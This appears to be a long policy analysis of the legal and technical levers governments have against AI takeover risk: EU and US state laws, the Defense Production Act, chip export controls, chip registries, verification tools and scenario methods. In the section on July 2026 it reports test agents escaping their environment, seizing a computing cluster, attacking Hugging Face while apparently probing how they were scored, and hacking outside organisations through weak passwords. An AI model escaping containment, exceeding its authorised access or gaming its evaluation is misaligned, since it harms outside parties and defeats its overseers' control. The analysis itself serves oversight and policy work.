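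New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said a new unit in the Department of Financial Services would oversee it, and that the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Audits under an Illinois law, SB 315, begin in 2028.

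SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws, and neither gives officials anything like the Commission's power to take a model off the market. Their penalties are small for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing power. They mainly help officials by giving them early information, provided that the law's definition of an incident includes the events officials are worried about.

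### CAISI and the Defense Production Act

The US federal government's AI expertise and its compulsory powers sit in different offices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the expertise. It tests frontier models and advises on the results, but only by agreement with the companies. It can't demand a model or fine a company that refuses, and a bad test result does not by itself delay a release.

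The president has the compulsory powers, mostly under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 705 lets the government collect information about industry, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term might deter its executives. Marsh thinks the government could probably use this section to compile a detailed account of computing power in the United States.

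In October 2023 Joe Biden used Section 705 to order the Commerce Department to make companies report on the training and safety testing of very large AI models. Critics argued that Congress meant the section for surveys of industrial capacity, not for continuous supervision of a new technology. Supporters answered that its wording is broad and that a government can't plan for defence without knowing what its industry can do. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before a court had settled the dispute.

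The act's stronger powers let a president make companies put defence contracts ahead of other orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. The president in *AI 2027* uses the act to move computing power from five companies to a sixth, and a real president could argue that the act allows this. But to control the general distribution of a material on the civilian market, he would first have to find that it was scarce and essential to national defence.

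It is much less clear that a president could use the Defense Production Act to halt training, because Congress wrote it to increase industrial output and a halt would reduce output. Government lawyers might argue that the act lets them allocate a company's chips to other work, which would have the same effect as a halt. The company's lawyers would answer that the government had enough chips and was using the act to gain control. A judge would probably be more receptive to the government's argument after a disaster, which would be too late for an official trying to prevent it. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them every few years.

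| Who acts | Power | Trigger | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Demand documents and information | A check on whether a company is complying | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| European Commission | Inspect a model, including code and weights | Insufficient answers, or a suspected systemic risk | The same |
| European Commission | Require changes, or restrict or withdraw a model | Need shown by an evaluation or a breach; faster in an emergency | The same |
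| California's attorney general | Enforce disclosure and incident reports | A missing framework or an unreported incident | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's attorney general, from 2027 | Enforce disclosure and incident reports | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| CAISI | Test models and advise | The company's agreement | None |
| US president | Collect information from industry | A defence purpose | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison |

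### The escapes of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some unreleased models could hack. According to IFP, agents running on these models broke out of their closed environment, took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services. About 700 agents took part, and their main target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that they got out partly through a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software.

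Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. This happened because a testing partner had misconfigured the environment, giving Claude a real internet connection when it should have been attacking a simulation. Claude got in by simple means, such as guessing weak passwords.

Parts of this resemble *AI 2027*, in which many copies of one model coordinate without permission. But these agents do not seem to have been seeking power. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. Officials therefore faced something close to the early stage of a takeover scenario, caused by systems that were nowhere near able to carry out a takeover.

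### What governments did next

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Euronews reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily, but that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to the providers of the world's most advanced models. Officials wanted to know whether the companies run models in environments that prevent them from breaking out, how they use outside testers, and how they monitor models after release.

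On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, this time about the incidents themselves. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and whether any had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed the incident reports the act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

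Under any law that depends on reports, officials can confirm that a report has arrived and fine a company that hides an incident, but a fine can't make a company report an escape it hasn't noticed. Inspecting the company's machines would help, but by early December the Commission had not used its power to do so.

The companies replied on 24 November. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had publicly taken the first of several steps.

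The main obstacle to enforcing the EU's AI Act over the lab incidents is that it exempts research, testing and development work on a model before the model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the act covers such cases, and some lawyers say it doesn't. Bloomberg's sources argue that it does, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing their models as well as from selling them. They say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

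Both readings have support in the text, so the EU's judges may have to choose between them. If the lawyers who doubt the Commission's reach are right, the strongest AI regulator in the world has no authority over the stage at which most takeover scenarios begin. Even if they are wrong, the Commission will face political trouble for acting. It can fine an American company without American consent, but Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects the investigations to add to the tension.

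American officials had less legal power to use. California's SB 53 was in force in July, but IFP says that neither it nor the RAISE Act would have obliged OpenAI to disclose the attack, probably because of how a critical safety incident is defined. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only where this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the company is the first to judge whether it does. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, but a less open company might have decided that it didn't have to.

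The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI had disclosed anything about the attack. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, so this could become the most forceful American action. But the agency usually deals with harm to consumers and competitors, and it has no special authority over how companies train or contain models.

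Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. Virkkunen said several American states were also investigating. Australia held a hearing after a breach of a portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. Officials can use inquiries and hearings to force executives to explain themselves, and a Senate committee can issue subpoenas, but officials cannot use an inquiry or hearing to order a company to change how it tests its models.

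On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. It could still matter if breaking it embarrasses a company before customers or investors. Signing an accord also lets an administration be seen to act without using its legal powers.

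Four days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Every group in RAND's rogue-agent exercise had asked for such a channel, which needed only the two governments' consent. It does not require either government to limit anything. IFP wants American officials to use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways for the two countries to check on each other.

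### The pauses that companies chose

The companies themselves took the most drastic measures of 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got past the company's network controls during training. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

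These pauses came closer to the halts called for in takeover stories than anything a government did that year. In *AI 2027*, a committee has to vote on a halt, but OpenAI's management stopped some of the work itself after an agent had done damage.

Nobody outside the companies can hold them to their pauses. OpenAI decides when its safeguards are good enough, and no official could order it to wait another month. Each pause covered only the work the company chose, and its competitors were free to continue theirs. The prospect of investigations may have made the companies more cautious, but they announced the pauses before most of the official inquiries, and a company whose agents have just attacked a partner's platform has its own reasons to stop. The pauses show that a short halt is practical for a company, but not that an official could impose one.

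### Proposals that name an office

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They wanted to slow the use of AI systems in AI research, which could speed up progress far beyond what people can supervise. The letter did not specify which office should act or what it should do. IFP wrote its report largely to provide those details, and nearly all of its 23 recommendations specify who should act.

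IFP's transparency proposal is for Congress. When IFP wrote, the bills that would fill the gap left by the state laws included the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government within 72 hours and say whether the model involved was used only internally. Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models used only internally. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, covers internal models that can speed up or automate AI research without being prompted to.

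IFP wants companies to publish far more about how quickly AI is taking over their research, such as how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems designed. Unlike many campaigners, it does not want a law to require this. It thinks legal duties should cover risk management and incidents instead. This makes the proposal easier to pass and reduces the danger that a new regulator would misuse its access. But the measurements left voluntary include some of the best early signs of runaway progress, and those are the ones a company racing its rivals has most reason to keep secret.

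Because these are still bills, they fail the second question for now.

The recommendation on CAISI is more practical. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and had earlier suggested a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, recommended $50–100 million, so the figure has some support on both sides of American politics. It is not far from the $51 million that Congress approved for the first medical stockpile in 1998, and Congress could include it in an annual spending bill, as it did with that sum.

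More money would let CAISI run more tests, but IFP also wants it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place its own staff inside frontier developers, where they could see research projects and models that are never released to the public. IFP also suggests direct contracts under which the government might pay for some of the computing power that a company's alignment researchers use. Officials could ask for access in return without a new regulatory law, though a company that doesn't need the money can decline.

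A bigger CAISI might notice an AI escape sooner, and its warnings would carry more weight than a company's own, but it would still have no authority to halt anything. IFP calls its figure a minimum and says that managing a coordinated response to fully automated AI research would probably take far more.

In response, IFP proposes that CAISI write guidelines on which kinds of automated research carry unacceptable risk, what should happen once a company reaches that point, and how to move people and computing power into safety work. IFP doesn't ask anyone to commit to the guidelines yet. It thinks much of their value lies in making government and industry plan together for what to do after a sudden jump in capabilities. An official could order CAISI to start drafting now, because writing such documents is already part of its job.

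The other proposal is Marsh's two-year joint congressional committee on AGI. Congress already has committees that cover technology, and Hawley's inquiry shows that one senator can start an investigation without a new committee. But Marsh argues that the existing committees are large and overburdened, and that few of their members follow AI closely. A small committee could gather the best-informed members of both houses and let them handle classified and confidential material that they can't discuss on the open floor. It could also issue subpoenas before a crisis, whereas Congress in *AI 2027* issues them only after the leak.

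Marsh prefers Congress partly because its many members have different values. He worries about one person or a small group gaining control of AI, and an administration is easier to capture than two chambers. Congress also has more continuity than a White House that changes hands every four or eight years. The committee could not order a company to stop, but it could find out what companies are doing and write a law giving an office the power to act.

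The government, including the executive branch, would need people who understand AI, and Marsh notes that officials already have ways to bring them in. The Defense Production Act allows the government to form a reserve of outside experts for emergencies, and agencies can borrow staff from universities and non-profit organisations. The main obstacle is government pay, because AI companies and even charities offer more. Marsh concedes that more expertise in government could do harm if an administration used it to take control of the industry, but he thinks that risk is minor in the United States and worth taking.

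## Are controls on AI chips and data centres the nearest thing to a vaccine stockpile?

American officials decide which countries may buy the chips needed to train frontier models, and they have used that power since 2022. They probably could not order a frontier developer to stop training a model.

Chips attract policymakers for much the same reasons that Plan A relies on them. They are physical objects made in a few factories, and most of them sit in data centres that are hard to hide. Smugglers have to move every chip, whereas stolen model weights can be copied any number of times. IFP compares tracking chips to how intelligence agencies track uranium and plutonium to help international nuclear inspectors.

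People who want governments to prepare for an AI takeover often begin with controls on chips. Their proposals range from rules already in force to equipment that nobody has built.

### Export controls

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the rules, partly to stop Nvidia selling chips designed to fall just below the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. US law lets the department block or allow exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. This makes export controls easier for one department to order than most other AI policies.

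Export controls are just as easy to loosen. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule requiring licences worldwide, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change official, and officials began to judge each licence application separately instead of refusing by default.

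Between December 2025 and May 2026 the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to House committee data cited by Reuters. Many may never have arrived, since Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero. The secret Chinese project in *AI 2040: Plan A* runs on the equivalent of 500,000 H100s. Officials approved more chips than that, though some were probably less powerful than H100s.

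A new rule tightened the controls again on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from Nvidia chips in other countries, especially Malaysia, which was legal because the chips never entered China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

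Data centres that already serve such customers have until February to get a licence or drop them. The rule exempts commercial uses such as social media, which may be hard to police because companies like Alibaba and ByteDance build advanced models alongside their ordinary business. But the rule had an effect almost at once. A day after it began, a Dubai-based operator that serves Alibaba gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal in Malaysia, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

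The rule's legal basis is less secure. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A court might conclude that the bureau needed that law first. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that departments disagreed about issuing it.

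Export controls do little directly against an AI takeover, because they restrict foreign companies. They would not have affected the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, or OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. At best they lengthen the American lead, which researchers in both countries put at roughly six months. A government could use the extra time to work on safety, but the controls do not require it to.

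### Location checks

BIS had only eight export-control officers stationed abroad last year to check that chips were where their buyers said they were. Congress has since voted more money, and the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and perhaps 65 a year later, Mint reports. One of these officers visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to inspect Nvidia-powered servers. According to an indictment, the company had sent the real servers to China and showed the officer dummies bearing stickers peeled off them.

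The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is meant to make this kind of fraud harder. It would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. As drafted, the bill would allow inspections, written assurances from companies or signals from the chips. Signals can show roughly where a chip is because nothing travels faster than light. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within a few thousandths of a second, it must be fairly close to Singapore. A slow response is less informative, since the network might be busy, but it would give an officer a reason to visit.

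In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nothing was in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia had confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software to show which country a chip is in.

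On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further, announcing that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to use this software, called Fleet Intelligence. The software tracks the chips' locations using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not said what would happen to a customer that refused.

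By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips a generation better than the H200 for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. None was law yet, but Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The bills gained momentum after media reports linked Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese spy. This is much as Kingdon would expect, since the proposal for tracking chips had been waiting for eighteen months and the scandal that helped it along had nothing to do with AI escaping human control.

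A kill switch would be more useful against a takeover than a location check because it could turn a chip off. Nvidia opposes the idea, arguing in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is a good one here, because an AI system skilled at hacking might be the first to find the switch. It could then disable the switch on its own chips or use it on everyone else's.

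### A chip registry

A chip registry would combine such information in one database, and Marsh suggests listing every AI chip above a certain speed. He thinks American intelligence agencies could find a large share of the world's AI computing power on their own, because data centres are large and run hot. IFP suggests searching with satellite images, heat sensors, intercepted communications, human sources and chip supply chain records.

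Marsh suggests using Section 705 of the Defense Production Act to count chips inside the United States. A count by owner and location is very close to a survey of industrial capacity, so the government would have a better argument than Biden had for his reporting order. Keeping the count up to date would be harder to justify, since companies would have to report sales and moves indefinitely.

BIS already collects some of the data a registry would need. The November rule lets American companies receive chips in the five newly restricted countries without a licence, but the shipments must be reported every month. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipients must report them, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter must. Licence applications and Fleet Intelligence would provide more data. The largest gap is probably chips sold abroad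 before anyone kept such records.

A registry does well on the five questions. The president can order it, the techniques exist, and Beijing doesn't have to agree to a first version. Officials could also judge the registry's completeness better than NASA can judge that of its asteroid catalogue, because Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold.

### Converting data centres

If the only way to be sure that a data centre isn't training a new model is to unplug it, enforcing a limit on training would also stop inference (running finished models to answer questions or do work), which earns AI companies most of their money. Marsh expects the companies to be extremely powerful by then and to lobby hard against any such plan.

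Under his conversion plan, the data centre would go on running models from an approved list. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or funds for the chip industry might pay for designing the equipment, and engineers would test it in small data centres. The government would then require new data centres to be ready for quick conversion, or relax other rules for owners who agreed to this. A new agency with a few thousand vetted installers and auditors would stand by to do the conversions.

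The research could start now, because agencies already fund projects like this. The order to convert would need a law, equipment that does not exist and staff who have not been trained. AI training is also hard to define, because companies now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successes, and much of that computation looks like inference.

An approved list could also fail if it included a dangerous model. OpenBrain's Agent-4 does its damage after its training is finished. If officials had approved Agent-4 before anyone suspected it, conversion would have stopped OpenBrain from training a successor but left Agent-4 in place. The plan would be most useful against a dangerous model that no one has trained yet.

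### Tools for checking an agreement

Conversion is one example of a broader kind of technology that lets one party check how another uses its chips. IFP describes four approaches:

- meters on data-centre equipment that record things like power use, from which inspectors can infer the type of work without seeing the data;
- secure features inside the chips that let an owner prove certain facts about how they are used;
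- spot checks, in which inspectors run a small sample of the work again and compare the results;
- a trusted AI system that reads a company's confidential records, answers a narrow question about whether it broke the agreement, and then wipes its memory.

The last of these depends on an AI system that both sides trust, which would be hard to achieve when they are disputing whether AI systems can be trusted.

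None of these is ready. Even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. IFP wants CAISI and the industry to lead a consortium that would set goals, give grants and lend out hardware. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions, about as much as the first year of the medical stockpile.

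IFP also wants a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of chips, signs mock agreements with the others about how to use it, and can win prizes by breaking an agreement undetected or catching another team breaking one. This is a sensible way to test equipment meant for hostile parties. CAISI could probably start before Congress gives it a bigger budget, because a 2010 law lets agency heads hold prize competitions with private money. Later, the consortium would build a complete data centre whose work outsiders could verify, and American intelligence agencies would try to defeat the checks.

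Project Vela, the Pentagon's effort to detect Soviet nuclear tests, is a precedent. It began in 1959, four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The research didn't cause the treaty, but it gave the negotiators some idea of what they would be able to detect. IFP argues that without better verification tools, an AI agreement made today would have to rely on intrusive inspections or on shutting data centres down.

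### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre waiting to connect to the grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT responded the same day by halting power approvals for new data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more and delaying its first group study of large users. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

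The scale of the requests helps explain the order. Texas faced an estimated 474 gigawatts of interconnection requests, about five times the highest demand its grid has ever met (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Much of this was speculative. In September, ERCOT put only 204 projects in its top tier, with a combined demand of 66 gigawatts, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

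Abbott asked about electricity, water, tax breaks and effects on neighbourhoods, but not about the danger of an AI takeover. Still, one official slowed construction in a state full of planned data centres within a day and without a new law, which no one alarmed by a takeover scenario has done.

In October two campaign groups noticed that the environmental agency was still clearing some construction permits despite the pause. The agency then shut down its automated filing system and made staff review paper applications, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The permit pause ended in mid-November, while the grid pause apparently continued, with ERCOT's reports due on 10 December. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium until legislators write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's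 *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

A pause like this would probably do little against a takeover. It affects only future buildings, so companies can go on training models in data centres that already have electricity, or build in another state. It also treats a hospital's computing centre much like a frontier developer's if both use enough electricity. IFP worries that a frightened public will demand a similar nationwide measure, such as a ban on AI data centres, which would slow dangerous research but also prevent many beneficial uses. Officials may impose a pause because voters dislike the buildings, whatever those voters think of superintelligence.

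### How far the comparison holds

| Measure | Who could order it | How ready it was in early December 2026 | What it would do with no limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | BIS, though it may need a law to cover rented computing power | In force | Slow Chinese companies |
| Location checks | BIS, if Congress passes the defence bill | Nvidia's software on over 100,000 chips | Expose some smuggling |
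| Chip registry | The president, through several agencies | Scattered records | Show officials where the chips are |
| Converting data centres | Agencies for the research, Congress for the order | Not built | Nothing |
| Verification tools | Agencies that fund research | Mostly not yet prototypes | Nothing |
| Grid pause | A governor | Used in Texas | Delay new data centres in one state |

A government can prepare a registry, a conversion plan and verification tools years before it needs them, without a rival's agreement and for a small part of its budget. The medical stockpile that followed *The Cobra Event* was similar in these respects.

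Vaccine stockpiles and chip controls both depend on a later decision to use them. A health secretary who releases vaccine in an epidemic offers something most people want. A president who used a chip registry to limit AI training would have to tell some of the world's richest companies to stop their most valuable work, and would probably want Beijing to do the same. A registry makes that decision easier to enforce but not easier to make. It is therefore closer to an asteroid survey, which can locate a threat but can't deflect it.

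A registry would have one use even without a limit. Vermeer's study of last resorts suggested that officials can act without terrible damage only while a rogue AI is running in a few known buildings. With a registry, they could find out which buildings to check and whom to call. Even a president who refused to pause anything would want that list during a crisis.

The comparison also fails because export controls are easier to undo than a stockpile. BIS can reverse an export rule in months, as it did with sales to China. Stockpiled medicines expire, but a new president can't cancel doses that have already arrived.

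### Ways round the controls

Smuggling is the most obvious problem with chip controls. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that smuggled chips provide about 22% of China's AI computing power, and chips rented abroad 24%, according to Mint. In March, American prosecutors charged three people with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, including servers full of Nvidia chips. Some in the industry expect the November rule to make smuggling worse, because small operators with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to disappear with their chips.

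These figures would be a serious problem for Plan A, which assumes that a secret project has about 1.5% of the world's chips. If China had a tenth of the world's AI computing power, its smuggled chips alone would be about 2% of the world total. But smuggled chips aren't necessarily secret, since many are presumably in large data centres that satellites can see, and Beijing could declare them if it joined an agreement. The danger to the plan is the part of that 2% that China would conceal.

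Chinese-made chips are harder to count because they don't appear in Nvidia's sales records. The factories that make them are large and few, so intelligence agencies could estimate their output, and controls on chipmaking equipment may slow production. A full count would need China's consent, because it would require a Chinese registry to compare with the American one, as Marsh suggests.

A second weakness is that training methods improve, so companies need fewer chips each year for the same result. If the number halved every year, a limit set to catch any project with 100,000 chips would, after five years, miss one that did the same work with about 3,000. Officials could keep lowering the limit, and a registry would help by showing them where the smaller clusters were. But eventually the limit would cover universities and ordinary businesses, and the checks would become either too burdensome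 or useless. Chip controls therefore give officials more time, but nobody knows how much.

Companies could also divide training among many smaller sites. Long distances slow training because the chips have to exchange results constantly, though engineers are getting better at training across sites. The November rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centres", sites that share work over a network, as one, but it would not catch a developer that concealed the links. A registry of chips instead of buildings would be harder to evade, but inspectors would have many more places to check.

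### Surveillance and cost

Location software can show where a chip is without showing what it is doing. Verification would go further, because it is meant to reveal how companies use their machines. IFP wants tools that reveal as little else as possible, and the meters and spot checks are attempts at this. Customers would still have to believe that the equipment does only what its makers claim, and foreign buyers may not trust a device the American government asked for. If they turned to Chinese chips instead, American officials would see less than before.

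A registry could also help a government that wanted to control AI itself, because a list of where the chips are would help anyone planning to seize them. Marsh supports a registry but is wary of laws that would let the government concentrate computing power. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting who may see the data and for what purpose, as it does for tax records.

The cost looks modest compared with what companies spend on chips. Location software adds some compliance work, and a few thousand auditors would make a small federal agency. Conversion might lead to much larger losses, mainly of research, but only if someone ordered it.

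### Would tighter controls help a deal with China?

IFP wants Congress and BIS to close gaps in the chip controls and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, so that the United States has more time and more leverage. Marsh thinks the effect on a deal with China depends on how much each side wants one. If Beijing is reluctant and Washington wants a deal, weakening China's position in the race might persuade it to negotiate, but if both are nearly ready to agree, doing so might make Washington less willing. He adds that the controls encourage smuggling, which makes an agreement harder to verify, and encourage China to make its own chips, which weakens later controls.

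Nobody can settle this without knowing what each government would accept, and the governments may not know themselves. But both sides could probably support selling better chips to buyers who accept verification. Marsh is more enthusiastic about this than about plain export controls. American companies would get their sales, inspectors would learn where the chips were, and Chinese buyers would have a reason to choose a monitored chip over a smuggled one. The policy would not suit supporters of the AI Overwatch Act, who want to keep the best chips out of China whatever the terms.

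BIS could write such a condition into its licences, because it already decides them case by case. When Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China, he announced that the US government would take a quarter of the proceeds.

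## How could a takeover story point officials to a remedy they can use?

Officials already have a few powers that would matter in a takeover, such as demanding a company's documents or counting its chips, but the plots of takeover stories seldom depend on them. To change that, a writer would have to work out which office could have acted, and with what authority, before deciding how the story ends. Two research groups have published methods for testing policies against imagined futures, and a writer could borrow from both.

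### Testing a policy by writing its story

Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explained in October 2025 how the AI Futures Project was preparing *AI 2040: Plan A*, which came out nine months later. The method is to take a proposed policy and write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether every government and company is still doing what best serves its own interests. Turner and Kokotajlo think it is a serious warning sign if nobody can write such a story. A successful story shows only that the policy meets a minimum standard.

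Some proposals fail because they set a goal without saying what officials should do after reaching it. For example, people who want the United States to beat China to AGI often don't explain what the government would do with a year's lead.

Other proposals, such as legal liability, miss the main danger. Liability would make AI companies pay for harm their systems cause. Turner and Kokotajlo apply it to the crisis in *AI 2027*, when OpenBrain has to decide whether to shut down Agent-4 and lose its lead. Liability might have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it hardly affects this choice, because if the company loses control of such a system, there may be nobody left to sue it. Turner and Kokotajlo accept that liability could matter a great deal in a different story, such as one in which criminals misuse a model while the courts still work.

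The method also changed their plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI system that could program better than any human. While writing, they realised that a robust deal would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist. So they added an earlier episode, a crash programme to develop that technology. They named it after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines.

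That correction is probably the most useful lesson for a writer who wants to reach officials. Turner and Kokotajlo started with a pause agreed by two governments, which fails the test for a usable remedy. They then asked what had to exist before the pause could happen, and arrived at a grant for monitoring equipment, which mostly passes the test.

Their questions are mainly about incentives, but a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that every scenario also makes assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule them and who will comply without enforcement. A writer could give every character sensible motives and still assign the crucial decision to an office without the power to make it. The second of the five questions, about which office has the power and the money, is meant to catch this mistake.

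A second problem is that a story describes one future in detail, and people tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it. Turner and Kokotajlo therefore advise writing several scenarios and choosing policies that would work in many plausible futures.

### Options for five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, starts with several futures. CFG's *The future of AI* (2025) describes five, which differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it:

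- Plateau, in which progress slows and AI settles into narrower uses;
- Big AI, in which a few companies dominate;
- Arms Race, in which the United States and China compete over AI;
- Diplomacy, in which an AI incident or strong evidence of danger pushes governments to cooperate;
- Takeoff, in which AI systems automate their own improvement.

Each has two endings. Takeoff is the closest to a takeover story.

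For *AI Preparedness*, seven CFG staff members scored more than forty possible measures for Europe on urgency, political tractability and difficulty, and noted how each would perform in five futures. CFG kept the twenty that held up best across those futures. Here are five of those measures, with their scores.

| Option | Urgency | Political tractability | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| More research on AI safety | Very urgent | High | Low |
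| AI tools to defend critical infrastructure from hackers | Very urgent | High | Moderate |
| Hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay | Very urgent | Middling | High |
| Equipment for verifying international AI agreements | Urgent | Middling | High |
| A single EU capital market | Very urgent | Low | High |

Half of the twenty are not specifically about AI. They include reforms of energy supply, taxation and company law that CFG thinks Europe needs in order to pay for anything else. Of all twenty, nine need mainly money, seven need legislation and four need both.

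CFG supports hiring experts because it considers expertise useful in any future. The Dutch government asked its scientific council for a report on AI and public values. The council took three and a half years to produce 500 pages, which did not mention large language models and were published three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Britain, by contrast, recruited former OpenAI and DeepMind staff within months.

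CFG argues that neither the United States nor China would trust the other to do the verification, so Europe could offer secure data centres where outsiders audit models from both. The plan would need both countries' consent, but Europe could build the centres before getting it.

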